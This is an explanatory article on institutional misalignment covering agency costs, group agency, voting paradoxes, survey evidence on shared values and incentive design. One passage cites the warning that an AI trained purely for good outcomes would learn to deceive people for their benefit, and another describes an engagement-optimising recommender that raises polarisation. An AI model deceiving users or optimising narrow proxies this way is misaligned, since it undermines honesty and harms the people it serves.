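# Institutional incentives and the misalignment of organisations with shared human values

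## What it means to call an organisation misaligned

Institutional misalignment is a lasting gap between what an institution's conduct promotes and the values shared by the people it affects. The word "alignment" comes from research on artificial intelligence (AI), where it means the fit between the goals a system pursues and the goals people want it to pursue. Complaints about such gaps are much older. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, could hardly watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Later critics went further, arguing that a company, a public agency or a government could be diligent and well run and still work towards ends that the public does not share.

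An organisation is a body with members, roles and a way of reaching decisions, such as a company, an agency or a charity. "Institution" is a broader term that covers both organisations and the systems of rules they work under, such as markets and states. An incentive is a reward or penalty that changes what a person or organisation has reason to do. Collectively held values are what a population cares about as a group, though scholars define the term in several competing ways.

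Suppose a town council hires a company to run the local buses. The council is the principal, the party that delegates a task, and the company is the agent, the party that carries it out. Their interests may differ, since the council wants a good service for its money and the company wants to keep as much of that money as it can. The same relation holds between residents and the council they elect to act for them, between shareholders and the directors they appoint to run the company, and between the depot manager and the drivers, whom she cannot see once they leave the yard.

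The best-known analysis of such arrangements is *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976). It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and gives it some authority to make decisions. If both parties look after their own interests, the agent will not always act in the principal's. The principal can reduce this divergence with incentives and with monitoring, which includes budgets and operating rules as well as inspection. The agent can offer "bonding". For example, the bus company might deposit a sum that it forfeits if it drops a route. Some divergence remains, and its cost to the principal is the "residual loss". Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss. An inspector on every bus would reduce the residual loss but would probably cost the town more than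 it saved. Jensen and Meckling find the same problem in universities, co-operatives, unions and government bureaus, and at every level of management.

The council also cannot avoid this problem by removing all discretion. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that delegation is useful because the agent has skill, knowledge or time that the principal lacks, and the agent can use these only with some freedom of action. A driver needs the freedom to leave the printed route to get round a flooded road, but she can also use that freedom to stop off at home.

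### Three places where the gap opens

The fault can lie in the bus service's official aim. Suppose the council instructs the company to run buses at the lowest possible cost, while most residents care about reaching the hospital and getting home at night. The company may then have honest managers and careful drivers, and fulfil its contract completely, but still leave the town without an evening bus.

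Suppose instead that the council wants what the residents want, a service that gets people where they need to go. It cannot easily observe whether the service does this, so it pays a bonus for every bus that reaches the terminus on time. Punctuality here is a proxy measure, a number that people reward because what they want is hard to observe. Drivers soon find that the surest way to make up lost time is to skip crowded stops. The council's aim has not changed and the drivers are not cheating, but the bonus pays for punctuality even when passengers are left behind.

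Even when an organisation has a sound aim and a well-chosen bonus, people can still use it for private ends. The depot manager may send the repair work to her brother's garage at twice the going rate. A councillor may keep a nearly empty route running because it passes his own street.

Each fault needs a different remedy. An auditor who catches the depot manager does not help the patient who cannot reach the hospital, and a new mission will not bring a bus to the crowded stop while the punctuality bonus remains. The faults also reinforce one another. A manager whose pay depends on the punctuality figures has a personal reason to assure the council that the figures are a good guide.

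Korinek and Balwit divide delegation in a similar way. A principal has to work out her own goals, convey them to the agent, and rely on the agent to turn them into the right actions, and a mistake can enter at any of these steps. Organisations convey goals largely through pay and promotion. Korinek and Balwit treat incentives as a workaround for a principal who cannot rewrite what the agent wants, but they observe that human principals sometimes can, as when managers and military leaders try to inspire people to take up a goal as their own. However, a scheme that covers only the principal and the agent leaves out other people affected by their decisions. The cost-cutting council knew what it wanted, stated its goal clearly and got what it asked for, but its residents did not get what they wanted.

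### From scandals to a systematic charge

Any of these faults could be an isolated case, caused by bad luck or a bad appointment. The claim that organisations *systematically* depart from what people value is much stronger, and a list of scandals cannot establish it. In a country with a million companies, some will always behave disgracefully even if the typical company behaves well, and reporters rarely cover the companies where nothing goes wrong.

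To support the stronger charge, a critic must explain why anyone in that position, with those rewards, would tend to act that way. The critic must also show how often it happens. For the buses, that means counting the passed stops as a share of all stops, in towns not chosen for their bad service. A rare event can still matter if the harm is great enough, but then the critic must estimate the harm.

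Calling an organisation misaligned also requires comparing it with a feasible alternative. A town that dismisses the company might get a municipal operator with faults of its own, or no buses at all. The economist Harold Demsetz used the term "nirvana approach" for judging real arrangements against an unattainable ideal, and defenders of existing institutions are right to complain of it. Falling short of such an ideal need not be a fault. Jensen and Meckling argue that a manager who owns only part of a firm will run it in a way that makes it worth less than if she owned all of it. They consider this fully consistent with efficiency, because nobody can get managers to act exactly as the owners wish without spending something on control.

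That defence covers only the people who have agreed to the arrangement. It leaves out external costs, the uncompensated harms that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it, such as the fumes that households along the bus route breathe. A firm could have almost no agency costs and still do much that its neighbours object to.

Once these demands are stated, it is often easy to see how much of the charge a writer has supported. Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, extend the vocabulary of alignment from AI systems to individuals, organisations, nations and the world, and find a "major misalignment between businesses and individuals" in how social media companies moderate content. They propose a specific mechanism. The companies earn advertising revenue from the time users spend on the site, so they promote the posts that draw the most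 likes, comments and shares, and users end up in echo chambers, hearing little from anyone who disagrees with them. Hou and Green also cite one very grave case, the attacks on minorities in Myanmar. They do not estimate how often such harm occurs, or how divided the same users would have been on a platform with a different source of income. They note that some users see attempts to restrict harmful posts as a violation of free expression, so part of the apparent gap between companies and the public may be a disagreement within the public. Their account of the mechanism is a plausible hypothesis, which is much more than a list of scandals, but their evidence does not establish it.

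### Whether an organisation can have goals

A company may want things only in a figurative sense, but it still counts as an agent under Korinek and Balwit's deliberately broad definition, which covers any entity that it is useful to describe as pursuing goals. A business qualifies because one can describe it as making a product to earn profits, and universities and governments qualify too. The label depends on context, so Korinek and Balwit would call a robot an agent while it is working and a piece of metal when someone recycles it for scrap.

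In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defended the stronger view that certain organisations are agents in their own right, over and above their members. A group agent, in this sense, forms and acts on aims and judgements that are not simply those of its members. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* gives the conditions for agency. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as desires. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those desires in light of those beliefs. A bus company looks like a fair candidate. Its ridership reports and accounts settle what its staff will treat as fact, its adopted plan settles what they will try to bring about, and it buys buses and hires drivers accordingly.

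List argues that we have a provisional reason to think some organised groups really are agents. His first premise is that we cannot make sense of how these groups behave without ascribing agency to them. His second is that if we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for much the same reason. List supports the first premise with examples from social science. Economists model the firm as a rational actor, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union the same way during the Cold War. He adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested, calculating agent better than any human being does.

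The argument covers only groups that count as agents. The pedestrians on a street do not form an agent, because treating them as one would explain nothing. According to List, workers on strike do not form one either, because the individuals remain the ones acting, even though they act together and share intentions. An organisation can be an agent despite open internal conflict. A company whose board is bitterly divided over its direction still counts as one so long as outsiders need the company's own aims to explain what it does.

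A sceptic can accept that "the company wants to expand" is useful shorthand but deny that we need it, because a full account of the directors, managers and shareholders would explain everything the shorthand explains. List and Pettit's best answer draws on the fact that majority votes on related questions can contradict each other even when each voter's views are consistent.

### The discursive dilemma

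Suppose the bus company has a board of three, Ana, Ben and Chloe. Its standing policy is to open a new night route if, and only if, enough people would ride it and the company can staff it safely. The directors vote on each condition.

| | Would enough people ride? | Can the company staff it safely? | Open the night route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
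| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent. Ana accepts both premises and therefore the conclusion, while Ben and Chloe each reject one premise and therefore the conclusion. But the majority view is inconsistent, because the board votes two to one that people would ride, two to one that the company can staff the route, and two to one against opening the route, which contradicts its own policy. This is called the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars found the same pattern in courts where several judges vote on both the issues in a case and the verdict. The dilemma can also arise when the votes happen at different times. A board that settled demand in January and staffing in February could find in March that its earlier votes commit it to a route that most directors oppose.

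The board has two obvious ways out. It can vote only on the conclusion, but then it rejects the route without a reason that a majority of its members accept. Or it can vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow, but then the company opens a route that two of its three directors think it should not open. Boards, courts and agencies that must give reasons and stand by them later have reason to vote on the premises. If they do, the organisation will sometimes be committed to a judgement that most of its members reject, and in this sense a group's view can differ from its members' view. The company's position depends entirely on what Ana, Ben and Chloe think and on the rule for combining their votes, but one could not learn it by asking each of them whether to open the route.

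Voting on premises also has a weakness, as the same table shows. Ben thinks the route is unsafe and wants to stop it. The route goes ahead if he votes honestly, but if he pretends to doubt the demand, the board votes two to one against that premise and rejects the route. The board is then on record as holding that too few people would ride, although two of its three members believe the opposite. Members who care more about the outcome than the record have an incentive to do this regularly, and a group that keeps acquiring false beliefs in this way begins to look like a poor example of an agent, although people also talk themselves into convenient beliefs without ceasing to be agents. Still, the account works best for organisations whose members have reason to vote sincerely.

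### The firm as a web of contracts

Jensen and Meckling object to describing organisations as if they had objectives of their own. They argue that most organisations, including universities, hospitals, cities and the federal government as well as companies, are legal fictions that serve as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals such as workers, lenders, suppliers, customers and owners. They call it "seriously misleading" to ask what a firm's objective should be or whether it has a social responsibility. In their view, the people who contract through a firm have conflicting objectives, and the firm's behaviour is the balance they arrive at, much as a price is the balance that buyers and sellers arrive at. They therefore think we should not treat a company as a person, just as we do not treat the wheat market as one.

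Only individuals make decisions and bear the results. A fine on the bus company comes out of somebody's dividends, wages or fares, so a campaigner who wants to "make the company pay" hasn't said which people should pay. Analysing firms in terms of individuals also explains things that the older picture of the firm as a single profit-maximiser could not, such as why lenders restrict what borrowing firms may do and why managers volunteer to have their accounts audited. Gindis, in *On the Origins, Meaning and Influence of Jensen and Meckling's Definition of the Firm*, quotes Jensen's later summary that "firms don't act, only individuals act". Jensen thought that because individuals look after themselves, there was almost no chance that they would all behave like one simple maximiser.

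Gindis also shows that the definition had a political setting. In 1970 allies of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader began campaigning to put representatives of civil society on the board of General Motors. By 1976 a Senate committee was holding hearings on corporate rights and responsibilities, where Nader pressed for federal charters for the largest companies. Jensen and Meckling took the other side of that debate. In 1978 they warned that regulation was likely to make the corporation disappear completely, which has not happened. This setting helps to explain why they dwelt on the costs that reformers would impose on stockholders, though it doesn't make their definition wrong.

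Spiegel (2026) makes a more recent attack from outside economics in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*. She draws on the anthropologist Michael Tomasello, who traces human morality to our ancestors' capacity to hunt and later to live together under shared norms. People who hunt an antelope together have a common goal, and each knows that the others have it too, whereas people who run to the same shelter in a storm each have their own goal. Spiegel accepts that hunting together is a special kind of behaviour but denies that it creates a new being. A rule combines individual intentions into a synchronised intention, and the theory never requires anything beyond individuals. She objects that List and Pettit infer from the way we talk about groups that what we talk about exists.

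Both objections are right that there is no company apart from people and the arrangements between them, and List and Pettit do not dispute this. By Spiegel's own account of their position, a group's attitudes rest on those of its members as a mind rests on neurons. The dilemma adds that the arrangements help explain what the group decides. Someone who knew exactly what each director thought about the night route, but not the voting rule, could not predict whether the buses would run. The comparison with the wheat market is also weaker than it first appears, because boards routinely adopt a joint judgement, minute it, and come under pressure to act consistently with it the following year, which buyers and sellers of wheat never do.

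The remaining dispute is mostly about what counts as an agent. Group-agency theorists often use a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which a thing is an agent if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as one. On that test, "the company has goals" and "the company behaves as if it had goals" mean nearly the same thing. And according to Gindis, Jensen conceded in 1983 that treating the firm as a single profit-maximiser is a convenient abstraction for some purposes, such as predicting how output will respond to a change in price.

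### Which claims need a group agent

Most of the charges that critics bring against institutions could still be true even if Jensen and Meckling are right. Critics claim, for example, that a bonus for one number draws effort away from everything else, that firms which leave their costs to others undersell firms which do not, that governments adopt policies most voters oppose, and that co-operatives treat their workers differently from companies with outside shareholders. Each claim is that people in certain roles, under certain rules, will tend to act in a certain way, and researchers can test it by watching what they do. None of these claims requires the organisation to want anything. A wheat market could leave people hungry year after year without having any intentions, and that would be a lasting gap between an institution's conduct and what people value. An organisation can also have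 an official aim without having a mind, because the aim is set out in a document such as a charter or a ministerial order. Jensen and Meckling's own theory predicts misaligned conduct from the rewards that individuals face.

Saying that a company itself did wrong, in addition to whatever its managers did, assumes that the company is capable of wrongdoing. Group agency is not enough to establish this. List treats moral agency as a further and more demanding condition, and defends only tentatively the view that some corporate bodies meet it. An organisation must also be an agent if it is said to have values of its own that reformers must change, or to resist correction in order to protect its goals, as distinct from employing people who protect their jobs. Comparisons between companies and AI systems, which List also draws, require group agency only if they attribute goals of their own to both,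 and not if they treat both merely as processes that strongly optimise for a narrow target.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit draw a distinction between two kinds of AI alignment that helps explain the example of the cost-cutting council and its obedient bus company. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects other people. It has social alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of society at large, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Korinek and Balwit complain that writers on AI often say "our" values without saying whose. The same terms apply to organisations if the operator is replaced by the owners of a company or the ministers above an agency.

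In their first example, a programmer named Ted builds a system to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data because he wants fair results. The system still makes biased choices because it picks up names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. This is a failure of direct alignment, since the system does not do what Ted wanted. In the second example, a programmer named Mark builds a system that recommends posts to hold users' attention on a social network. He learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and he carries on. The system does what Mark wanted but harms society.

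In a variant of the story, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. Korinek and Balwit then count the same system, with the same effects, as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave it too narrow a goal. An observer who looked only at the effects could not tell the two stories apart. The same holds for organisations. When drivers pass crowded stops, no one can tell from the record alone whether the owners would be appalled to hear of it or have known for years.

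Misdirected rewards and private ends are failures of direct alignment. They harm the principal as well as everyone else, so the principal has reason to find and correct them. The principal has no such reason when the official aim itself is at fault, and better management may then make things worse. If a factory's owners profit by dumping waste in a river, for example, a plant manager who works harder for them will dump more. Korinek and Balwit therefore expect social alignment to require outside intervention through norms, laws and markets. They distinguish operators who break existing norms from activities that cause a new kind of harm that no norm yet covers. More enforcement addresses only the first problem.

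A system can be socially aligned even if some people lose from its choices. Korinek and Balwit say that external costs need not fall to zero, but decision-makers have to give them the weight that society would. A system that creates a lot of value and displaces some workers may well be worth having. Society's preferences are incomplete, however. People may agree that A is better than B and better than C without agreeing how B compares with C. Korinek and Balwit therefore call a system socially misaligned only when its choices contradict a ranking that people generally share. Where there is no shared ranking, any choice will be contentious, but it does not make the system misaligned.

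Whether an organisation counts as misaligned can also depend on which group of people one considers. Korinek and Balwit describe two fiercely competing corporations, each with an AI system that serves its own workers, shareholders and suppliers. Each system is socially aligned at the level of its corporation, though it seriously damages the rival. Society as a whole permits this as long as consumers benefit and everyone keeps the law, so both systems are aligned at that level too. If the corporations began to win customers by deceiving them, their own staff and shareholders might be as well served as before, but the wider public would have a complaint. Larger groups also tend to agree on less, so there are fewer choices on which anyone can show that an organisation has gone against the group's values.

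## What counts as a collectively held value

To judge how far a company departs from the public's values, a researcher must first decide where to look for those values. The obvious places are what people buy and click on, what they say in surveys, what they endorse after deliberation, what their laws require or forbid, and the few norms that nearly everyone accepts. These sources can lead to quite different verdicts on the same company.

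Social media platforms such as Instagram do well if we judge what people value by what they click on. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of active social media users at 5.24 billion in late 2025, with a typical user spending more than two hours a day on the platforms. Economists call a preference that shows in behaviour a "revealed preference". They have good reason to trust it, because people give up time or money for the products they choose but give up nothing when they answer a pollster.

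Survey answers are much less favourable. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of young adults wished several widely used platforms had never been invented. According to a Pew Research Center headline listed in Opinion Today's *Topline* (2026), a majority of Americans support banning social media for children under 16. Pollsters can ask about things that no individual can buy, such as a school where none of the pupils are online. But people do not always act on their answers. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that people say they want accurate information but choose to share falsehoods, which therefore spread farther and faster online than the truth.

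Deliberation could change the verdict again. Suppose a citizens' assembly, a panel of residents drawn by lot, spends several weekends on the proposed ban. Most members start in favour. They then learn that Instagram can enforce an age limit only by checking every user's age, including adults', and they decide to leave teenagers' accounts alone and make the company turn off most notifications by default. Unlike most survey respondents, the members have heard the other side and thought about it. But they no longer think like the public they came from, and the organisers chose which experts they heard.

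The legal answer depends on the country. Australia bars children under 16 from having social media accounts. In the United States, according to Bursztyn and colleagues, a bill to restrict children's use was still before Congress in mid-2026, although Pew found majority support for a ban. A US court also dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Laws have the advantage of coming from a procedure that also binds the losers. However, legislators are slow, and a ruling under competition law does not show whether people are glad that Instagram exists.

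The narrowest standard for judging an organisation uses only norms that nearly everyone accepts. By this standard, Meta would be at fault if its managers lied to parents about a danger they knew of. But it doesn't settle whether it is wrong to build a feed that people find hard to stop using, because people disagree about that.

None of these tests shows that a company acts rightly. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that we cannot work out what we ought to do just from what people do or already believe, since they could be mistaken. For example, a bus company that refused to carry a despised minority might closely match its town's values. Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. The test of deliberation comes closest to this proposal.

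### Why use does not prove approval

Revealed preference has the most data behind it, but a recent experiment shows where it can go wrong. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied how college students value TikTok and Instagram. According to their later policy brief, the researchers asked more than 1,000 US students how much money each would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. To encourage truthful answers, they said they would later draw a dollar amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept. A student willing to deactivate for $50 had no reason to ask for $80, because she would then miss a $60 offer she would have accepted.

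The researchers then changed the situation. In one version, they would also ask the other participants at the student's university to deactivate, and some presumably would. In another, all the participants there, including the student, would deactivate together, and she could say either how much she would need to be paid or how much she would pay to make it happen.

| Four weeks without the app (averages) | TikTok | Instagram |
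|---|---|---|
| Payment users required to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users required when others were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Amount all students, including non-users, would pay for everyone to quit | $43 | $9 |

About 90% of users put a positive value on TikTok and Instagram when their friends' use stayed the same. But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus at all. So did 83% of students who did not use TikTok and 56% of those who did not use Instagram.

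These answers are consistent. Suppose a student's well-being is 10 if nobody on campus uses Instagram, 4 if everyone uses it except her, and 7 if she uses it too. If everyone else uses it, she will join, and she will want compensation for the 3 points she would lose by leaving on her own. She would also give up as much as 3 points to have the whole campus leave. Her daily use shows only that she prefers 7 to 4, because nobody offered her the choice of 10.

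Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others use it, though they would prefer that it did not exist. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. Only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without Maps, an app with no social side, so it is unlikely that the students were just expressing a general dislike of their phones.

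The result is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Users would pay only $6 on average to clear Instagram from campus, and fewer than half of them put a negative value on Instagram, so the average reflects strong feelings in a large minority. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for a collective break, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without the app. Perhaps some of them want a month off with their friends and the app back afterwards. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the students are not typical of all users. Some of the team also founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media.

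Even so, the experiment shows that people's use of a product of this kind is not enough to conclude that they are glad it exists. That inference is safer for something like a kettle, since a person without a kettle is no worse off when her neighbours buy one. The experiment also doesn't show that most people want a ban. Many of the students valued the platforms and benefited from them, and Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that broad restrictions on adults would make sense.

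### What Americans say they share

Surveys avoid this trap because pollsters can ask respondents what kind of world they would prefer, but respondents disagree. In May 2026 Gallup and With Honor, an organisation that supports military veterans in politics, surveyed more than 3,000 US adults. One question listed 12 values and asked which ones most Americans share, regardless of politics or background. Hot Air's *Gallup* (2026), a commentary on a conservative website, quotes the results. No single value got a majority, although 76% of respondents picked at least one and 46% picked three or more. Freedom came first with 38%, followed by patriotism with 32% and service with 30%, while only 13% picked honesty.

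What Americans believe about each other's values may not match the values they hold themselves, so a value can be very widely held while most people doubt that it is. Capitol City Now's *Democrats and Republicans share core values but still distrust each other* reports a poll by the research organisation NORC and the nonprofit Starts With Us. About nine in ten people in each party agreed that compassion, personal responsibility and fairness are important, but only about a third in either party saw those values in the other side.

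Republicans and Democrats differed when Gallup asked which three values the country most needs today. RedState's *What Do Americans Value Most?* (2026), another conservative commentary, reports that 46% of Republicans named patriotism but only 6% of Democrats did. Equality ranked first among Democrats, at 44%, but eleventh out of 12 among Republicans. The parties were much closer on honesty, which 38% of Republicans and 32% of Democrats named. Since respondents could name only three values, a low rank does not mean that people reject a value. Large majorities in both parties also said that respecting different values is more important than having all Americans share the same ones.

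An earlier survey found broad agreement that certain values are important, but partisan differences over which matter most. In April 2025, Gallup and Aspen Ideas gave about 2,000 adults a list of 23 values. More than 80% called respect, family, freedom and trustworthiness important, according to Religion Unplugged's *Family, Faith And Freedom*. But when respondents chose their top three, 48% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats included faith. The Washington Examiner's *Family ties, and splits* reported that 66% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats included family.

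The same thing happens with political principles. *Americans Show Consensus on Many Democracy-Related Matters*, by Jones and Maese, reports on a Gallup survey of over 20,000 adults for the Kettering Foundation, in which 83% rejected political violence and 84% thought the country benefits from a mix of cultures. Eight in ten agreed that everyone has a right to free, nonviolent expression, and 5% disagreed. Yet respondents split almost evenly, 48% to 50%, on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for meeting basic needs. About seven in ten Democrats chose the government, and about seven in ten Republicans chose individuals.

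Companies mostly face the harder question of how to choose between widely shared values. When Instagram's moderators decide whether to take down a cruel post, they have to weigh free expression against compassion, and knowing that both are popular does not help them. Rankings of companies by public priorities and studies of whether governments do what their publics want also rely on survey answers, so their results will depend on whether respondents had to make such trade-offs.

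### When majorities contradict each other

Asking everyone for a full ranking and counting the majorities can fail to settle the trade-offs. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered this in 1785. Suppose the town with the bus company has money for one improvement, and its residents fall into three groups of equal size.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
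| Evening workers | Evening buses | Lower fares | Electric buses |
| Daytime riders | Lower fares | Electric buses | Evening buses |
| Households along the route | Electric buses | Evening buses | Lower fares |

Evening buses beat lower fares two to one, with the votes of evening workers and the households. Lower fares beat electric buses two to one, with the votes of evening workers and daytime riders. Electric buses beat evening buses two to one, with the votes of daytime riders and the households. Each resident ranks the three options consistently, but majority voting produces no consistent ranking, because each option loses to one of the others.

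The council could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If the first vote is between evening buses and lower fares, evening buses win and then lose to electric buses. If it is between lower fares and electric buses, lower fares win and then lose to evening buses. The option left out of the first vote always wins the second, so the official who sets the agenda can decide the result. The cycle is also a problem for critics of the company. Whatever the company does, two-thirds of the town would have preferred something else, so critics could always prove misalignment if a majority were enough to prove it.

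In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could do better. He held that a fair rule should always turn people's rankings, whatever they are, into a complete and consistent ranking for the group. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. No person should be a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always follows whatever the others think. Arrow's theorem is that, with at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, no rule can meet all these conditions.

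Of these conditions, practical voting rules usually break the one about pairs. Suppose the council gives two points for each group's first choice and one for its second, and all three options tie with three points. Daytime riders then read about battery fires and move electric buses to the bottom of their list. Evening buses now beat lower fares by four points to three, though nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

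The theorem rules out a general method that turns any set of rankings into a coherent public ranking while meeting Arrow's conditions. It does not show that every public is incoherent. If the council is deciding how many evening buses to run, and each resident likes a number less the further it is from her own favourite, majority votes cannot form a cycle and the middle resident's favourite wins. Simple majority rule also works when there are only two options. Another way to avoid the theorem's result is to take account of how strongly people feel, as Bursztyn and colleagues do when they average sums of money, though $20 means more to a poor student than to a rich one. We can also give up completeness and accept, as Korinek and Balwit do, that society ranks some options and leaves others unranked.

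### Whether a society has values at all

The economist James Buchanan thought Arrow had asked the wrong question. In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), he argued that only individuals have ends and values, and that calling a society's choices rational or irrational treats the society as a being that exists apart from its members. If no such being exists, there is no reason to expect voting to produce a consistent ranking, and an inconsistent result is not a failure.

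Buchanan even saw some good in cycles. A stable majority can impose its will on the same minority year after year, but when majorities shift, today's losers can join tomorrow's winning side, and the community can try a policy and replace it. In the bus town, daytime riders who lose the vote on evening buses have a reason to keep taking part in the debate, because they can join with the households next year.

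His objection works against anyone who speaks of "the will of the people" as though a country had made up its mind. List and Pettit's defence of group agents would not help them much, because a population, unlike a company's board, has no procedure for reaching joint judgements.

The best reply is that a value is collectively held when nearly all the members share it, which doesn't require a social mind. "The town wants its drivers sober" can simply mean that almost every resident wants this, a fact about residents that Buchanan has no reason to deny. He and Gordon Tullock later used unanimous agreement as the benchmark for judging constitutional rules, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962).

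Requiring near-unanimity also prevents cycles. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in the bus cycle, so support for the three steps cannot average more than two-thirds across the town. If a judgement counts as collective only when more than two-thirds of people accept it, no three judgements can form a cycle. With ten options, a person can agree with nine of the ten steps, so the threshold has to be nine-tenths. This rule will not produce a complete ranking, but the judgements that pass will not contradict each other in this way.

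A test that requires nine-tenths agreement covers very little. Even the rejection of political violence, at 83%, would fail it, and opinion is far more divided in most disputes about companies. A small group that profits from a harm may also be large enough to prevent near-unanimous objection to it. A critic who appeals to near-unanimous norms can therefore bring only a few charges, though they will be hard to dismiss. One who wants to bring more has to rely on majorities or averages, and should state which rule she is using and for which population.

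### Thick models of value

All the methods so far start from people's choices, answers or rankings. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that such data are too limited because they record what people choose but not why. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from her family. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences in their place.

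In an example from Edelman and colleagues, a person joins a social network because she wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommendation system has no measure of connection, so it uses engagement instead, such as how long she scrolls. The company's managers look at daily active users, and its investors look at quarterly revenue. An evening she spends comparing herself unhappily with strangers may add as much to each of these figures as an evening when an old friend gets back in touch. By the time the investors see the revenue, nobody in the chain has the information needed to tell the two evenings apart.

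A "thick" model of value would keep more of that information. It would record the reasons behind a choice, the social setting, and how one value supports another, as when someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. One version describes a value by what a person pays attention to when she chooses. If the value is connection, this might include whether her friends talk openly with her and whether she could ask them for help. Edelman and colleagues want such models to separate values from fads and addictions, represent goods that people can only have together, and apply to new situations. They compare them to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but doesn't dictate what people say.

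The obvious worry is paternalism. If a woman scrolls for three hours a night, it seems presumptuous for a researcher or a company to say that she really values something else. Edelman and colleagues reply that their approach is pluralist and imposes no single picture of the good life. They also argue that preference-based methods are less neutral than they look. Welfare economists who exclude choices made under addiction, or who ask what people would want with full information, have already judged which choices count.

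The second argument is right that everyone has to make such judgements, but it does not settle who should make them. The students who would pay to have TikTok removed from their campus raise no problem of paternalism, since they are reporting their own view of their own lives. The difficult case is a student who has thought about the three hours she spends on it each night, would pay nothing to change them, and is told that they are compulsive. A thick model avoids paternalism here only if she can correct it and her correction is final. But Edelman and colleagues also want to pick out what "most people would recognize as legitimate values", which gives the majority a say in whether her reasons count. Unusual but respectable values, such as solitude, would probably be accepted, but the model might class online gaming as an addiction even for someone who considers it her main interest in life.

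Knowing what people value does not settle how to act on it. An app could remind the student of an aim she had set herself and ask whether the evening had gone that way, or it could lock her out or lie about how long she had been online. Kazeev and Phan warn that an AI system trained purely for good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own benefit. They would therefore make honesty a fixed limit, so that no benefit can justify a lie. The same limit seems sensible for a company or a public agency. Governments have an additional problem, because Americans disagree about whether government should promote values at all. A Gallup poll reported in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Poll shows Americans’ confidence in US moral values continuing to decline* found Republicans and Democrats far apart on the question.

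Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples, so it is too early to know how often they would get people's values wrong. They also would not remove the bus town's cycle. If the council knew why the evening workers wanted a late service, it might think of an option not on the list, such as a shared taxi from the depot after nine. But if the three groups still ranked the options as before, the council would still have to choose between those options, even though it understood the groups better.

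## How rewarding a measure draws an organisation away from its aim

A town council paid bus drivers a bonus for punctuality, and some drivers left passengers behind, which nobody on the council wanted. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic explanation of why such bonuses have unwanted effects. It starts with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill the basic skills tested. Most earlier models gave the worker a single task, so a bonus could change only how hard she worked. When she has two or more tasks, a bonus also changes how she divides her effort among them.

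### A teacher with two tasks

A small version of the model shows both effects. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary chooses to spend 12 hours a week on tested skills, such as arithmetic, and 12 on untested ones, such as reasoning. Her pupils' scores rise in proportion to the hours she gives to tested skills, and the school offers her *b* dollars for the score gain from each extra hour. Let *u* be the hours she adds to tested skills and *v* the hours she adds to untested skills, which is negative if she cuts them. The strain of departing from her preferred week is equivalent to losing 5(*u*² + *uv* + *v*²) dollars. The tasks compete through the *uv* term, because extra time on one makes an extra hour on the other more tiring.

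The teacher chooses *u* and *v* to make *bu* − 5(*u*² + *uv* + *v*²) as large as possible. She adds tested hours until the strain of one more, 10*u* + 5*v*, equals the bonus *b*. Untested hours earn no bonus, so she adjusts them until the strain of one more, 10*v* + 5*u*, is zero, giving *v* = −*u*/2. Solving the two equations gives *u* = 2*b*/15. With a bonus of $30, she spends four more hours on tested skills and two fewer on untested ones.

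Suppose an hour on tested skills is worth $90 to the school and an hour on untested skills is worth $120. The combined gain to the school and the teacher is the value of the teaching minus the strain on the teacher. The bonus itself doesn't count toward this total, since the school can lower her basic salary to offset it.

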